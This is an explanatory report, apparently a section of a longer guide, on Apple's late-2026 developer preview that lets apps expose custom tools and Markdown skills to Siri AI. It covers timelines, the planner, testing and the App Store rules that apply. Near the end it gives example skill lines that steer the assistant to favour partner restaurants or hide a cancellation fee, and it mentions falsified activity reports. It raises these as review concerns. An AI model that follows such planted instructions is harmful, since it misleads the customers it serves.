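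The EU exclusion affects developers as well as customers. Apple said in June that developers located in the EU would not be able to test Siri AI features on iPhones, iPads or watches, although many of them sell apps worldwide. In August one of these developers, Noel133708, asked in *Supported end-to-end testing route for EU-based developers targeting Siri AI* whether Apple offered a remote test device or another approved arrangement. An Apple engineer replied with a link to the company's page for interoperability requests. Unless Apple changes this, a developer in Berlin can test a custom Siri AI action on a Mac but not on an iPhone, even if the app's customers are in New York.

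## 3 November 2026: what Apple opened and what it held back

On 3 November 2026 Apple began letting developers connect custom actions to Siri AI, whether or not a schema covers them. The food-ordering company could now have Siri AI carry out "reorder" when someone asks in an ordinary sentence for last Friday's curry. For the time being, only members of the company's own team can do this.

### The announcement

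Apple posted the news on its developer site at 10 a.m. Pacific time, two hours after it announced the first 27.3 betas of its six operating systems. *Apple opens Siri AI to all developers* (Rijo, 2026) quotes much of the post and picks out three changes. Any app can offer Siri AI its own actions, such as checking a delivery or placing an order. Developers can write skills, which tell Siri AI how to combine several actions. Siri AI can also find any content an app has added to the Spotlight index, even if it doesn't fit a schema.

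Apple described this last ability as new, but over the summer a participant in its developer forum had reported hearing from Apple engineers that Siri AI could already do it. Apple has not explained the discrepancy. Developers who indexed their content before November because of such advice may want to check whether customers on the public release can find it.

Apple says the preview is open to "any developer". Developers need no new entitlement, so Apple did not pick the participants. The new features run on iPhones, iPads, Macs and Vision Pro headsets that support Apple Intelligence. Apple left out the Apple Watch and the Apple TV, although both received a 27.3 beta that day and Siri AI already runs in beta on the watch.

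Apple presented the preview to developers mainly as a way to reach customers. It wrote that people's growing use of Siri AI "means more customers can discover and use apps just by asking", and that thousands of developers had already built integrations with Siri. Rijo points out that Apple didn't say how many people use Siri AI or how many requests go to other companies' apps. A company deciding whether to build custom actions over the winter would want those figures, especially since app makers described a slow start for apps in ChatGPT.

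Apple said it had begun adding the new abilities to apps, starting with 15 of its own: Mail, Messages, Calendar, Reminders, Notes, Journal, Finder, Files, Preview, Shortcuts, Safari, Maps, Weather, Photos and Music. In Apple's examples, a user finds a coffee shop they visited last week, or archives files they haven't opened in over a year. Viticci (2026) reported in *Siri AI's Evolution Is Both Surprising and Obvious* that the first beta of iOS 27.3 came with three skills written by Apple, including one for selecting and editing text in Notes. Other developers can use these skills as models.

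### Who can use the new actions

Whether a custom action works depends on how the app reached the device.

| Stage | Who has the app | Can Siri AI use its custom actions? |
|---|---|---|
| Development build | The developer, on registered devices | Yes |
| Internal TestFlight | People with a role in the developer's App Store Connect account | Yes |
| External TestFlight | Invited outsiders | No |
| App Store | The public | No |

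AI Strides' *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to Developers* (2026) reports that the new integrations do not yet work in App Store versions of apps. A customer who installs the 27.3 beta would therefore still have to use a set phrase to reorder through the App Store version of the food-ordering app.

Excluding outside testers limits what a company can learn. Its own staff can check whether "reorder" charges the right card and returns the right arrival time, but they are less useful for finding out how customers will phrase the request. People who built the action know its name and will tend to say "reorder", while a customer might say "same again" or "the usual, please". A company with a large staff can at least recruit colleagues who have never seen the code. A developer who works alone has few people to ask and must give each of them a role in the account.

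Apple will not accept apps with the preview features until spring, so a company that wants to fix a bug in its public app in January will need a version without those features for the App Store, alongside the one its staff are testing.

### What developers can release now

Developers can still use the older ways of integrating apps with Siri AI. They can submit apps to the App Store with actions that fit the 13 primary domains, and customers can use those actions through ordinary requests. Apps can also offer App Shortcuts with set phrases.

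Apple still recommends schemas where they fit. Voorhees reports that Apple's engineers said schemas give developers the best chance of getting Siri AI to respond, because Apple has already made sure they work. The developer of a to-do app therefore has little reason to wait for spring to connect the app's basic tasks. The developer can adopt the reminders schemas now and keep custom actions for anything unusual the app does.

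The food-ordering company has no schema for its main task, so for now it can release "reorder" only as an App Shortcut. In the spring it can mark the same intent as a tool, which is Apple's term for an intent that Siri AI can call directly from an ordinary request. Most of the work, such as finding the old order and placing the new one, would carry over.

### What "a few months" and "spring" could mean

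Apple told developers that customers would get the features in a few months and that App Store submissions would open in the spring, but it gave no exact date for either. Both time frames could refer to the arrival of the first third-party apps with custom actions. Customers could also get the new features in Apple's own apps first and in third-party apps later.

Voorhees expects iOS 27.3 to arrive in January, "if history is any indicator", and to include one of the new features for developers. That feature will let them customize how results from their apps look in Siri, much as Apple does for its own. Tools and skills will follow in the spring.

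Voorhees inferred the January date, but the most recent precedent suggests a slightly later release. On 30 January 2026, Apple was still testing iOS 26.3, the previous year's equivalent of iOS 27.3. MacRumors' *What to Expect From Apple in February, Including Revamped Siri in Beta* (2026) predicted its release in the first half of February. On a similar schedule, iOS 27.3 would reach customers about five weeks before the spring equinox, compared with eleven weeks if Apple released it at the start of January.

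"Spring" is even less exact. Apple presumably means spring in the northern hemisphere, but meteorologists and astronomers date that season differently.

| Possible date | Days after 3 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027, start of meteorological spring | 118 |
| 20 March 2027, spring equinox | 137 |
| 31 May 2027, end of meteorological spring | 209 |
| 21 June 2027, end of astronomical spring | 230 |

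A company planning a product launch around Siri AI has to allow for a difference of 16 weeks between the earliest and latest dates.

Apple has since released a second developer beta of 27.3. *Posts tagged with "Siri AI"*, on MacStories, describes a new Siri mode that the beta added to the iPad's Camera app, but gives no firmer date for submissions.

AppleInsider's *Siri AI won't get more control of Apple apps until Spring 2027* (2026) concerns Apple's own apps, not App Store submissions. Both are due in spring 2027, which suggests that Apple may be planning a larger Siri AI update and could open submissions alongside it, though Apple has not said this. If so, the opening date for submissions depends on when that update is ready, and a delay to one could delay the other.

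The gap between iOS 27.3 and the submission window would most affect developers of diary apps, web browsers and weather apps. Most of the 15 Apple apps have competitors that can already use schemas, such as rivals to Mail and Notes. But Apple's journaling and browser schemas work only in the Shortcuts app, and weather apps have no domain at all. If Apple releases the new abilities in Journal, Safari and Weather with iOS 27.3, competing developers will have to wait weeks or months before they can offer anything similar.

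### Rules to follow and software that may change

Apple has said that terms and usage policies will follow, but not when. Until then, a company can build an action but won't know whether Apple will allow it or, for example, charge for orders placed through it.

According to Rijo, Apple also warns in its documentation that both the App Intents programming interface and Siri's behavior may change during the preview. Developers will usually notice an interface change quickly, because their code will stop working or Xcode will flag a problem when they next build the app.

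Changes in Siri AI's behavior are harder to spot because they can alter the result even when the app's code stays the same. Siri AI might respond to "same again, please" by choosing "reorder" in one beta and by showing the customer a list of past orders in the next. Developers therefore have to repeat their tests with each beta, and a good result in November does not guarantee one in spring.

These two uncertainties call for different precautions. Clear descriptions of an app's actions and content should remain useful whatever Apple decides, because Spotlight and Shortcuts also use them. A business plan that depends on taking payment through Siri AI, or on Siri AI choosing one app over another, is much riskier until Apple publishes the terms.

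### Why developers have to wait

Apple has not explained why it is keeping submissions closed until spring, so possible reasons have to be inferred from how it set up the preview.

Apple may well have held back because the software is unfinished. Siri AI is still labelled a beta, and Viticci writes that Apple had to "fundamentally improve" the system that plans Siri AI's steps before it could support custom actions. AI Strides considers the reliability of the new integrations unverified. Apple also has reason to be careful after the Siri delay of 2025.

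But software problems alone don't explain why Apple shut out external testers, because companies use external testing to find faults in unfinished software. A few thousand outside testers would show Apple far more about how Siri AI chooses between actions than the developers' own colleagues can.

Unfinished policy explains that restriction better. Apple first reviews an app when the developer wants to send it to external testers, which is where the preview stops. Without settled rules, Apple's reviewers would have to decide case by case whether Siri AI may, say, spend a customer's money without asking again. Closing external TestFlight avoids those decisions. Voorhees's timetable fits this explanation because it puts the custom displays, which change only how results look, ahead of the tools and skills that let Siri AI take actions.

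A good objection to the policy explanation is that Apple could have applied its existing App Review Guidelines to custom actions while it worked on the rest. OpenAI opened its preview with draft rules. Apple could have done the same, unless it expects the final terms to differ a lot from its current rules.

Server capacity could also be a factor in the delay. Private Cloud Compute handles the requests that call custom actions, so every additional tester adds to the load, and TestFlight allows far more external testers than internal ones. Apple plans to limit daily use of Siri AI, which indicates that it takes the cost of these requests seriously, but there is no direct evidence that a server shortage caused the delay.

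Apple may also want to give developers time to prepare. Few outside apps were ready when Siri AI came out in September, and Viticci notes that developers have to modernize their intents before they can benefit. A common opening date in spring could also give Apple more apps to show customers at once. This would explain why Apple announced the preview months ahead. It explains less well why App Store submissions are closed until spring, because a developer who finishes in January could submit then without delaying others.

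Policy best explains what Apple opened and what it held back, and software or capacity may explain why the wait is so long. If Apple publishes the terms in January but keeps submissions closed, the technology probably needs more time. If custom actions work well in Apple's own apps when iOS 27.3 arrives and Apple still hasn't published the terms, policy is the more likely cause of the delay.

### How developers reacted

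Tsai collected responses from developers and technology writers in the week after the announcement, and most were enthusiastic. The developer Greg Pierce wrote that the change "sounds amazing" and that he had not expected it before Apple's next developer conference. Apple usually saves changes of this size for that conference, which it held in early June 2026. Viticci called the move "a major reversal for a mid-cycle update".

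Pierce was surprised by when developers would get the tools, but customers may not get the resulting apps much earlier than he had expected. If Apple opens submissions only at the end of spring, the first apps could appear around the time of the 2027 conference or after it.

Jordan Morgan, who writes about programming for Apple devices, was relieved that the domains were gone. He wrote that under the old system, "we still had to squeeze our apps into boxes Apple picked." Developers had raised the same problem on Apple's forum over the summer, when they could find no schema for tags or hiking trails.

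Others were pleased with the design. Steve Troughton-Smith said Apple had built "exactly what I was looking for", and thought that other AI agents, such as Claude or Codex, could use the same written instructions. Anders Borum was "extremely happy" but wanted to be able to offer an intent only to Siri AI.

None of the developers Tsai quotes mentions the spring date or the missing terms. He quotes only short extracts from a few people, who were reacting to the technology within days of its release. Companies that plan to take orders or payments through Siri AI have more reason to worry about the terms, and their views may well differ.

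The only clear objection came from Rui Carmo, a blogger in the European Union, where Apple does not offer Siri AI on the iPhone. He called the announcement "vaguely insulting and highly disingenuous". Apple's phrase "any developer" is accurate for him only if he tests on a Mac or a Vision Pro. Some people in the EU have Siri AI on other devices. A MacStories writer in Italy, for example, gets it through an American Apple account and a US region setting, but this is a personal workaround, not the documented testing route that Noel133708 asked Apple for in August.

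## How custom actions and skills work in the 27.3 betas

To act on "reorder last Friday's curry", Siri AI has to find the right order and pass it to the right action. Wider access to the Spotlight index helps it find the order, and tools help it pass the order to the action. Skills are for requests that need several actions.

### Tools

An intent becomes a tool when its developer adds the annotation `@AppIntent(.tool)`. Intents with a schema in one of the primary domains do not need it, according to AI Strides, which relays an account of Apple's guidance by the news site Unite.AI. "Reorder" has no schema, so the food-ordering company has to add the annotation before Siri AI will respond to anything but the set phrase.

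Apple requires developers to opt in before Siri AI can use their existing intents, partly to encourage them to test each one first. According to Gubarenko, Apple's engineers said that choosing a tool from ordinary language is a different problem from matching a set phrase. An older intent might work for an obvious request but fail when someone words the request unusually.

The engineers described the code change as small. Writing good descriptions may take longer, because Siri AI has a built-in definition of an email draft but not of "reorder". Suppose the food-ordering app has two tools, one described as "Repeats an order" and the other as "Repeats an order weekly". If a customer asks for "the curry again", Siri AI could set up a weekly order by mistake. The descriptions "Places a past order once more" and "Sets up a weekly delivery" would be harder to confuse.

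Tools can also take several inputs from one sentence, including free text, and Siri AI can work out the units. This should help the developer who asked over the summer how an app could support the command "set the bass on the bedroom speaker to 4". A single tool could take the speaker, the setting and the level as separate inputs. The engineers said clear titles and descriptions for the inputs help Siri AI fill them in correctly.

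A developer can define a temporary entity for inputs that belong together, such as the airports and dates in a flight search, and Siri AI creates it when needed. This entity describes a request the customer has just made, unlike the entity for last Friday's curry, which points to an order in the app's records.

A tool can run in an app extension, which the engineers said generally starts faster than the full app, though they did not guarantee a speed. The tool runs on the device that received the request. If an iPhone app remotely controls a Mac app, Siri AI will not automatically carry an action from one to the other. The engineers advised building the intents into both apps and having the apps communicate with each other.

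### Content in the semantic index

The semantic part of the Spotlight index matches content by meaning, so a search for "running shoes" could find a product that the shop calls "trail trainers". Siri AI's new access to entities without a schema matters most for apps with unusual content. The developer of the hiking app in Apple's sample code could index each trail with its length and difficulty as properties. A user could then ask for "that easy walk by the lake", and Siri AI could search the indexed trails for it. The developer would need to add a tool only if Siri AI should also act on a trail, such as by starting navigation.

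Developers can require authentication for an entity's sensitive properties, according to AI Strides, again relaying Unite.AI. A bank could let Siri AI find an account by its nickname but make the customer unlock the phone before seeing the balance.

### A request that involves three apps

Viticci quotes one of Apple's examples, which begins "send my favorite sneakers to my partner in" and ends with the name of a messaging app. The user doesn't name the app that holds the sneakers.

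| Part of the request | What supplies it | What Siri AI must infer | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "my favorite sneakers" | Entities from the shopping app | "Favorite" means shoes the user saved in that app | The user has saved three pairs, or has saved shoes in two apps |
| "my partner" | Contacts | Which person the user means | Contacts does not identify the partner, or lists a business partner |
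| "send", with the messaging app's name | An action in the messaging app | What information about the shoes to include | The message has the product name but no picture or link |

In Apple's description, Siri AI finds the saved sneakers, identifies the partner and looks that person up in Contacts. It then sends the shoe information through the messaging app. The two companies do not have to write code for each other's apps, because Siri AI moves the content between them.

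The shopping app only has to supply an entity here, so its developer may not need a tool. The messaging app can probably use the messages schema, which was already available in September. The preview adds the ability to find the shoes in this case.

The quality of the result still depends partly on the shopping app's developer, because Siri AI can pass on only the details it finds in the entity or elsewhere. If the entity has only a product name and an internal stock number, the partner may receive just the name and have to search for the shoes.

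Some mistakes would stop the request, while others would let it finish with the wrong result. If Siri AI finds no partner in Contacts, it can ask the user. If it chooses the wrong pair of shoes, the message still goes out, and the user may not notice until the partner replies. An intent can offer the user a list of options before it continues, according to Apple's *App intents*, so the messaging app could ask which of two people called Alex should receive the message. But it could not catch the wrong shoes, because it has no record of the user's favorites. Each app can check only its own part of the task, and Siri AI is responsible for making the parts fit together.

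### Skills

Siri AI can combine tools without a skill, but a skill is useful when the tool descriptions don't make the right approach obvious. Apple's documentation, as Viticci quotes it, suggests that a skill explain which intent to use for each step, what order to use them in, how to tell similar intents or entities apart, and "what not to do".

Developers write each skill as a text file in Markdown, a simple way of formatting plain text. The file opens with a short header in YAML, a format for labelled values. Voorhees compares these files to the skills programmers already write for AI coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code. Viticci reports that Apple fully supports Agent Skills, the published specification those skills follow.

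Imagine a restaurant-booking app with three tools. "Find tables" searches for free tables, "book table" reserves one, and "cancel booking" gives up a reservation. A customer says, "Move Saturday's dinner to eight." None of the tools moves a booking, so Siri AI has to combine them. A skill for this might look as follows:

```
---
name: change-booking
description: Moves an existing restaurant booking to a new
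  date or time, or changes the number of guests.
---

1. Find the customer's existing booking. If more than one
   could match, ask which one they mean.
2. Use the find tables tool to look for a table at the same
   restaurant.
3. If the requested time is full, offer the nearest free
   times. Do not choose one for the customer.
4. Use the book table tool to reserve the new table.
5. When the new booking is confirmed, use the cancel booking
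   tool to give up the old one.

Do not use this skill for a new booking.
```

Step 1 relies on the index, where Siri AI can find Saturday's dinner without a fourth tool if the app has added the customer's bookings as entities. The later steps refer to each tool in ordinary words, as the engineers recommended. In their example, a skill should mention the "get car tool" instead of the intent's name in the code. They also advised developers to make the names, descriptions and instructions support one another.

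The order of steps 4 and 5 protects the customer. If Siri AI cancelled first and someone else then took the eight o'clock table, the customer would have no booking. But the engineers stressed that a skill only guides the model. It does not guarantee the order of the steps, and Siri AI can still call "cancel booking" directly.

The engineers recommended using a single tool for a sequence that must always happen in the same order. The restaurant company should therefore write a "move booking" tool whose code gives up the old table only after securing the new one. The skill could still tell Siri AI to ask which booking the customer means and to offer other times. Those steps depend on the conversation, and a small change in their order would do little harm.

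### How the planner uses a skill

Viticci found signs of how this works in the firmware of the iOS 27.3 beta. Apple's code calls the part of Siri AI that works out the steps the "agentic planner". He lists four new items in it:

- `available_skills` lists the skills that Siri AI can choose from, with their names and descriptions but without the full text.
- `view_skill` loads the instructions of one skill.
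- `activated_skill_instructions` holds the loaded instructions for the current turn of the conversation.
- `get_skill_response` lets the system receive the skill's result or a follow-up question.

Viticci calls all four "tools", but they belong to Apple's planner and do not count as tools in a developer's app. By his descriptions, `view_skill` and `get_skill_response` are functions, and the other two hold information.

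Viticci describes only the individual items, so the sequence here is an inference from those descriptions. When the customer asks to move Saturday's dinner, the planner already has the name "change-booking" and the skill's one-sentence description. It matches the request to the skill and loads the five steps, which stay available while it works on the request. It then calls the app's tools. If eight o'clock is full, the skill returns a question about other times as its response.

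Loading a skill's full text only when necessary probably keeps the planner's working material short, since a phone may have dozens of apps with several skills each, and most requests need none of them. Siri AI therefore decides whether to use a skill largely from the description in its header. If the restaurant company had written only "Helps with bookings", Siri AI might load the skill for new reservations too. The final line of the file excludes new reservations, but Siri AI cannot read that line until it has loaded the skill.

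Viticci noticed that Apple's own skills for managing files describe Siri AI's tools by comparing them to bash commands, the typed instructions that programmers use to control a computer. Language models learn from large amounts of text about such commands, so the comparison may help Siri AI understand an unfamiliar tool. Other developers could try comparing their tools to commands or concepts that a model is likely to know.

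### How Siri AI chooses an app

How Siri AI chooses an app depends on whether the action has a schema. For an action that has one, such as sending a message, Siri AI bases the choice on the user's history and any app the user names. The engineers advised developers to report when people perform the same action by hand, because Siri AI can use those reports in choosing. Someone who always texts through one messaging app can then ask Siri AI to send a text without naming the app.

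For custom tools, Siri AI first limits which apps it considers. Gubarenko's notes give four examples of when an app's tools are available:

- the user names the app;
- the app is on the screen;
- the app has an active Live Activity, a panel that follows something in progress, such as a delivery;
- Siri AI has found one of the app's entities in a search.

According to AI Strides, which draws on Unite.AI's account, Siri can also use an app that is already part of the conversation. After asking the restaurant app for a table on Saturday, a customer could presumably say "make it six people" without repeating the app's name.

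Benjamin Mayo of 9to5Mac, whom Tsai quotes, gives the example of a ride-sharing app. If a passenger says "change the ride address" while a Live Activity shows the progress of their car, Siri AI links the request to the app behind the Live Activity. It can then select that app's tool for changing the address and prompt for the new one. Once the trip has ended and the Live Activity has gone, the passenger would have to name or open the app, unless one of the other conditions applied.

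The engineers said these conditions reduce ambiguity. A phone with 100 apps and 40 tools per app would have 4,000 tools, but if the passenger's ride-sharing app is the only one in use, Siri AI has to choose among at most 40.

More than one app can still qualify. For example, the passenger might also have a meal on the way, with its own Live Activity, and say only "change the address". Siri AI might then ask which app the passenger means, or it might guess. The engineers did not describe a setting for choosing a default app for custom tools. How far Apple may favor one company's app over another's depends on the missing terms.

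The sources differ slightly on closed apps. AI Strides reports that requests to an app in the background must include its name, while Gubarenko's notes suggest that a search result is enough. If the notes are right, "reorder last Friday's curry" could work without the user opening or naming the food-ordering app, because the search for the order would make "reorder" available. A developer can check this on a test phone in a few minutes.

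These rules favor apps that people already use. If someone asks for "a table for two tonight" without naming a restaurant app or having one in use, nothing prompts Siri AI to consider such an app's tools. For custom actions, the preview seems to help people use apps much more than discover them, although Apple promoted it to developers for both.

### The technical limits

An app can have up to 40 tools. Gubarenko and Voorhees report this figure from Apple's sessions, and TWiT's *Apple Unleashes Siri AI for All Apps* (2026) mentions a cap of about 40 actions. Most apps are unlikely to reach the limit. The food-ordering app might need ten tools for searching menus, placing and tracking orders, and dealing with problems.

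The developer of a photo editor with 200 commands would have to choose which ones to offer as tools. They could combine brightness, contrast and sharpness into one tool called "adjust photo", which takes the setting and the amount as inputs. But a tool that also cropped, exported and deleted photos would be hard to describe and would go against the engineers' advice to keep each tool focused. The engineers recommended offering only as many tools as people need for meaningful tasks, even if that is well below 40.

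Siri AI can make up to 32 tool calls within a skill. The booking change needs only three, to find a table, book it and cancel the old reservation. A request that repeats an action can reach the limit. If a user wants to archive 50 documents and the tool handles one at a time, Siri AI could archive 32 at most. Neither Gubarenko nor Voorhees reports whether Siri AI would warn the user before stopping.

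The engineers recommended tools that accept many items at once. Apple provides EntityCollection for this. It passes a list of identifiers to the app without first loading all the details of each item. The user's 50 documents would then take one call instead of 50.

Fewer calls should also mean fewer mistakes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Siri AI chose the right tool and inputs 98% of the time, and that each choice was independent. It would complete a three-call task about 94% of the time and a 32-call task about 52% of the time.

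Custom tools rely on Private Cloud Compute, so they need an internet connection even if the app does not. For example, tagging an entry in a diary app may change only a file on the phone. A user can do this by hand on a plane without Wi-Fi, but Siri AI can't do it through a custom tool. The engineers said Siri AI can still perform some tasks on the device without a connection.

Processing requests on Apple's servers may make the age of the phone matter less. The engineers said apps' intents and skills had no additional limits on older supported phones, which go back to the iPhone 15 Pro. They contrasted this with the AI models developers can run on the phone itself, which vary between devices in availability and in how much text they can handle.

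### Why schemas are still the safer choice

Apple recommends schemas for their reliability, but they also make an app easier to reach. Siri can send "remind me to call Anna" to a to-do app that adopts the reminders schemas, even when the app is closed and the user doesn't name it, if the user's history points to that app. With a custom tool for the same job, the user would normally have to name the app or already be using it.

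A schema also saves the developer some work. When a developer selects one in Xcode, Xcode generates the initial code for the intent and its expected inputs, according to Apple's *Getting started with the App Intents framework*. With a custom tool, the developer has to choose the inputs and describe them well enough for Siri AI to fill them in.

These advantages do not justify forcing a task into a schema that doesn't fit it. If the to-do app created a reminder when a customer asked to book a cleaner, Siri AI could report success even though nobody had booked a cleaner.

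### Testing an integration before release

Apple provides separate tools for testing an app's code and for testing Siri AI's choices. The engineers recommended starting with App Intents Testing, which covers behavior that should be the same every time. It can check whether an intent runs, whether a query returns the right entities and whether content reaches the Spotlight index. It also checks the labels that connect entities to what is on the screen. These labels let a customer say "reorder this".

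Developers can then use Siri Evaluations, a framework for writing test requests and measuring the responses. These evaluations check which tools or skills Siri AI chooses and calls to reach the result. They do not use a second AI model to grade the answers, but Apple offers that kind of grading in a separate framework for apps that build on its models.

The order of testing makes faults easier to find. If "book table" passes App Intents Testing but then fails in Siri Evaluations, the developer knows that the code can book a table. Siri AI more likely chose the wrong tool or gave it the wrong date, so the developer can improve the descriptions instead of searching the code.

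For the restaurant app, a basic set of requests might include the following.

| Test request | Correct response | What the test would catch |
|---|---|---|
| "Move Saturday's dinner to eight" | Books the new table, then cancels the old one | Steps in the wrong order |
| "Can we eat an hour later on Saturday?" | The same, with the new time worked out from the old one | Failure on less obvious wording |
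| "What time is dinner on Saturday?" | Gives the time and changes nothing | A question that triggers an action |
| "Cancel Saturday", with two bookings that day | Asks which booking to cancel | A guess where Siri AI should ask |

AI Strides advises developers to test requests with the app on screen and again with it in the background. The restaurant company should run the same four requests both ways, because its tools may not be available when the app is closed.

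One successful run is weak evidence of reliability, since a language model can respond differently to the same words. Even 20 successes in 20 independent runs are consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of almost 14%. That rate might be acceptable for a question about opening hours but not for a cancellation. The engineers gave no schedule for repeating the tests.

Scripted tests can partly make up for the ban on external testers. A company can collect the phrases its customers use in emails and support calls, then run them as test requests. This will reveal some wording its staff wouldn't think of, but it won't show how customers react when Siri AI asks a question or misunderstands them.

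A developer asked whether Apple's usage limits on Siri Evaluations and Siri AI, which matter for large test runs, apply to the developer or to the end user. The engineers had no definitive answer and suggested asking on Apple's developer forum.

Apple gives developers some help before testing begins. AI Strides reports that Xcode includes a Siri Integration Advisor, which gives feedback on how a developer has connected an app. According to Voorhees, the Xcode 27.3 beta also includes skills for AI coding agents, so a developer can ask an agent to add Siri support and test it. These are separate from the app's own skills, which instruct Siri AI when a customer uses it.

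### Intents for Siri AI alone

Developers cannot yet offer an intent only to Siri AI, an option Anders Borum would like. They can make an intent available in the Shortcuts app but not to Siri AI by leaving out the tool annotation.

A developer might want a separate intent for each because Shortcuts and Siri AI get an action's inputs in different ways. In Shortcuts, a person builds an automation in advance and fills in each input on the screen, so short labels and fixed choices work well. Siri AI fills in the inputs from a sentence, so fuller descriptions and free text help. For the food-ordering app, the best Shortcuts action might be "Reorder", with a menu of past orders, while the best tool for Siri AI might accept a phrase such as "the curry, but without rice this time".

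If the company builds both, customers who open Shortcuts may see two actions with similar names and not know which to choose. Borum's proposal would let the company hide the second one. Until Apple adds such an option, developers can use one intent for both purposes or accept the duplicate.

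## The App Store rules that already apply to Siri actions

*Siri AI is now open to all developers*, Apple's post opening the preview, promised only "more details about the terms and usage policies". But Apple's App Review Guidelines and developer licence agreement already govern much of what an app can do through Siri AI. For example, if the restaurant-booking app charges a deposit, Apple's payment rules apply whether the customer taps a button or asks Siri AI.

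### The versions in force

The guidelines in force in December 2026 date from 16 October. The University of Washington's *Apple Developer announcements*, which collects Apple's headlines for developers, lists no later revision.

Three of the most important rules here are 2.5.11 on Siri, 2.5.2 on downloaded code and 5.1.2 on sharing personal data. None of them is among the changes Apple listed in October or those ConductAtlas (2026) found between the 6 February and 8 June versions, so Apple wrote all three before it announced Siri AI. Developers have to work out how they apply to tools and skills.

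Under the February wording of rule 2.2, any app that a developer submits for TestFlight testing should also comply with the guidelines. The restaurant company should therefore follow them now, even though Apple does not review internal builds.

### The rule written for Siri

Rule 2.5.11 began with SiriKit, the framework Apple introduced in 2016 to let apps handle a few fixed kinds of Siri request. In the early version that MacStories quoted, developers could offer only intents that their apps "can handle without the support of an additional app" and that users would expect. A meal-planning app, for instance, should not offer to start a workout. The rule now also covers Shortcuts and has three parts, some of which fit the new features better than others.

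| What the rule requires | Does it reach custom tools? | Does it reach skills? |
|---|---|---|
| Offer only intents that the app can handle alone and that users would expect from it | Probably, because a tool is an intent | Not directly, but it probably reaches each tool that a skill calls |
| Use relevant phrases, and no generic terms or other companies' names as alternative names for the app | Unclear, because the rule refers to phrases in a settings file and tools have descriptions in the code | Not by its wording |
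| Answer a Siri request as directly as possible, without advertising before the result or unnecessary questions | Yes, because a customer calls a tool through a Siri request | Probably, if the skill causes the advertising or the question |

The restaurant app's three tools easily meet the first requirement, because customers expect a booking app to find, reserve and cancel tables. A fourth tool that relied on another company's app to order a taxi would probably violate that requirement.

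Under the third part, a "book table" action cannot promote a wine bar before it reserves the table. It could apparently show the promotion afterwards, because the rule covers only the time between the request and the result. Before moving a booking, the app may ask which of two Saturday bookings the customer means, but it may not ask whether they would like to add champagne.

This preference for directness could discourage useful safeguards. The rule allows clarifying questions only when the task requires them. It does not forbid asking a customer to approve a £50 deposit, since that is a confirmation rather than a clarification, but it does not require confirmation even for an action the customer cannot undo.

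Apple's *App Review Guidelines* barely cover the descriptions that Siri AI reads when it chooses a tool. In the February version, rule 2.3.7 bars developers from packing an app's metadata with popular app names or irrelevant phrases "just to game the system". Its examples of metadata are app names, subtitles and screenshots. 9to5Mac reported another rule, from November 2025, that bars developers from using another developer's brand in an app's icon or name without approval. Neither rule clearly covers a tool description that claims the tool books tables faster than a named rival.

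A similar gap affects Live Activities, which can make an app's tools available to Siri AI. In June Apple added them to rule 4.5.3, which bans spam, phishing and unsolicited messages. If the restaurant company kept a silent Live Activity open all week before Saturday's dinner, customers could reach its tools without naming the app, and the Live Activity might not count as a message under the rule.

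### What the licence agreement adds

The licence agreement probably already covers custom tools and skills. In the October 2025 version, the definition of App Intents referred only to "app intent domains" and related functions (Apple, 2025). By August 2026, Apple had widened the definition to the whole framework, "including schemas, app shortcuts, app entities, donations, and other related implementations". Apple had not yet released custom tools and skills, but "other related implementations" is broad enough to include them.

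Those terms contain few rules specific to Siri. In the Apple forum post *Are there specific developer integration terms or agreements for Siri*, a developer asked whether Siri had separate terms, as Apple Maps does, and had found only "Section J" of the licence agreement. 9to5Mac quoted one clause of that section, which requires voice apps that people open with the iPhone's side button to start in a voice mode and respond appropriately to requests.

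Older versions of the licence agreement also barred developers from reporting false user activity through SiriKit. The same principle would matter for the activity reports that help Siri AI choose between apps. If a messaging app reported texts nobody had sent, Siri AI could send it more requests than its actual use justified.

Developers who build on Apple's models through the Foundation Models framework must follow separate acceptable use requirements, which Apple publishes outside the licence agreement and can update at any time. AppleMagazine's *Apple Developer Program License Agreement Changes After WWDC26* (2026) reported that Apple put its AI terms into a new subsection in June and updated the requirements for that framework. Having its tools called by Siri AI does not in itself bring the restaurant app under these rules, because the app is not prompting an Apple model. But Apple could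 also publish its Siri AI policies outside the licence agreement and update them at any time.

### Telling App Review about new features

Apple has long banned "hidden, dormant, or undocumented features". In October it moved this ban from rule 2.3.1 to a new rule, 2.5.19. Apple said the new rule covers apps that misrepresent themselves during review and then change after approval, for example by adding functions missing from the submitted version. Apple can remove both the app and its developer. *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Apple's summary of the October changes did not exactly match the published guidelines, so developers should check the rule itself.

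The February version of 2.3.1 also required developers to describe every new feature "with specificity" in their notes to App Review and make it accessible to the reviewer. Apple warned that it would reject generic descriptions. "Adds Siri support" would therefore not be enough for the restaurant app. A better note would list the three tools and the skill, and give the reviewer something to try:

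> Customers can ask Siri AI to find, book, cancel or move a table. To test a change, sign in to the demo account, which has a booking for Saturday at seven, and say "Move Saturday's dinner to eight."

The reviewer needs a demo account with an existing booking to test moving one. In its guidelines, Apple also asks developers to keep their servers running during review. For this app, the company would need a test restaurant with free tables, because otherwise the reviewer might book a table at a real restaurant.

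Customers will also make requests the company did not plan for. Someone might say, "Find somewhere cheaper on Saturday and drop the old booking," and Siri AI could combine all three tools without a skill. No developer can list every such combination, so a workable reading of the rule is that the company must disclose each tool and skill, but not everything Siri AI might do with them. Apple has not confirmed this reading.

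The company should also mention Siri AI in its App Store description, because *Guideline 2.5.1 Rejection*, Rejection Decoder's guide for developers, lists failing to mention a framework integration there among the common causes of rejection. The guide also quotes Apple's requirement that apps use only public programming interfaces and "run on the currently shipping OS". That requirement could help explain why Apple is not accepting custom tools while 27.3 is still in beta, but it would not explain a further wait once customers have 27.3.

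### Reading and updating the skill text

Apple will be able to read a skill because developers put its text inside the app, as Steve Troughton-Smith notes in a post that Tsai quotes. A reviewer could read the restaurant app's five steps in under a minute, and Apple could scan the files automatically. But Apple has not said it will do either.

Reviewers would have good reason to read skills, because a skill can cause a violation even when the code is sound. The restaurant company could add a line like "Always suggest our partner restaurants first" or "Do not mention the cancellation fee." The tools would still work as described, and a reviewer who tested one or two bookings might not notice a problem.

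Some evidence suggests that reviewers pay attention to an app's visible text. Caddora's *17 App Store and Google Play rejections in three months* (2026) is one developer's log of setbacks between 22 August and 23 November. Seven of the 13 from the App Store concerned the listing's name, words or pictures, although one was an automatic refusal of a name already in use. The log does not cover skills, which no developer can submit yet, and a listing is also much easier to check than a file inside the app.

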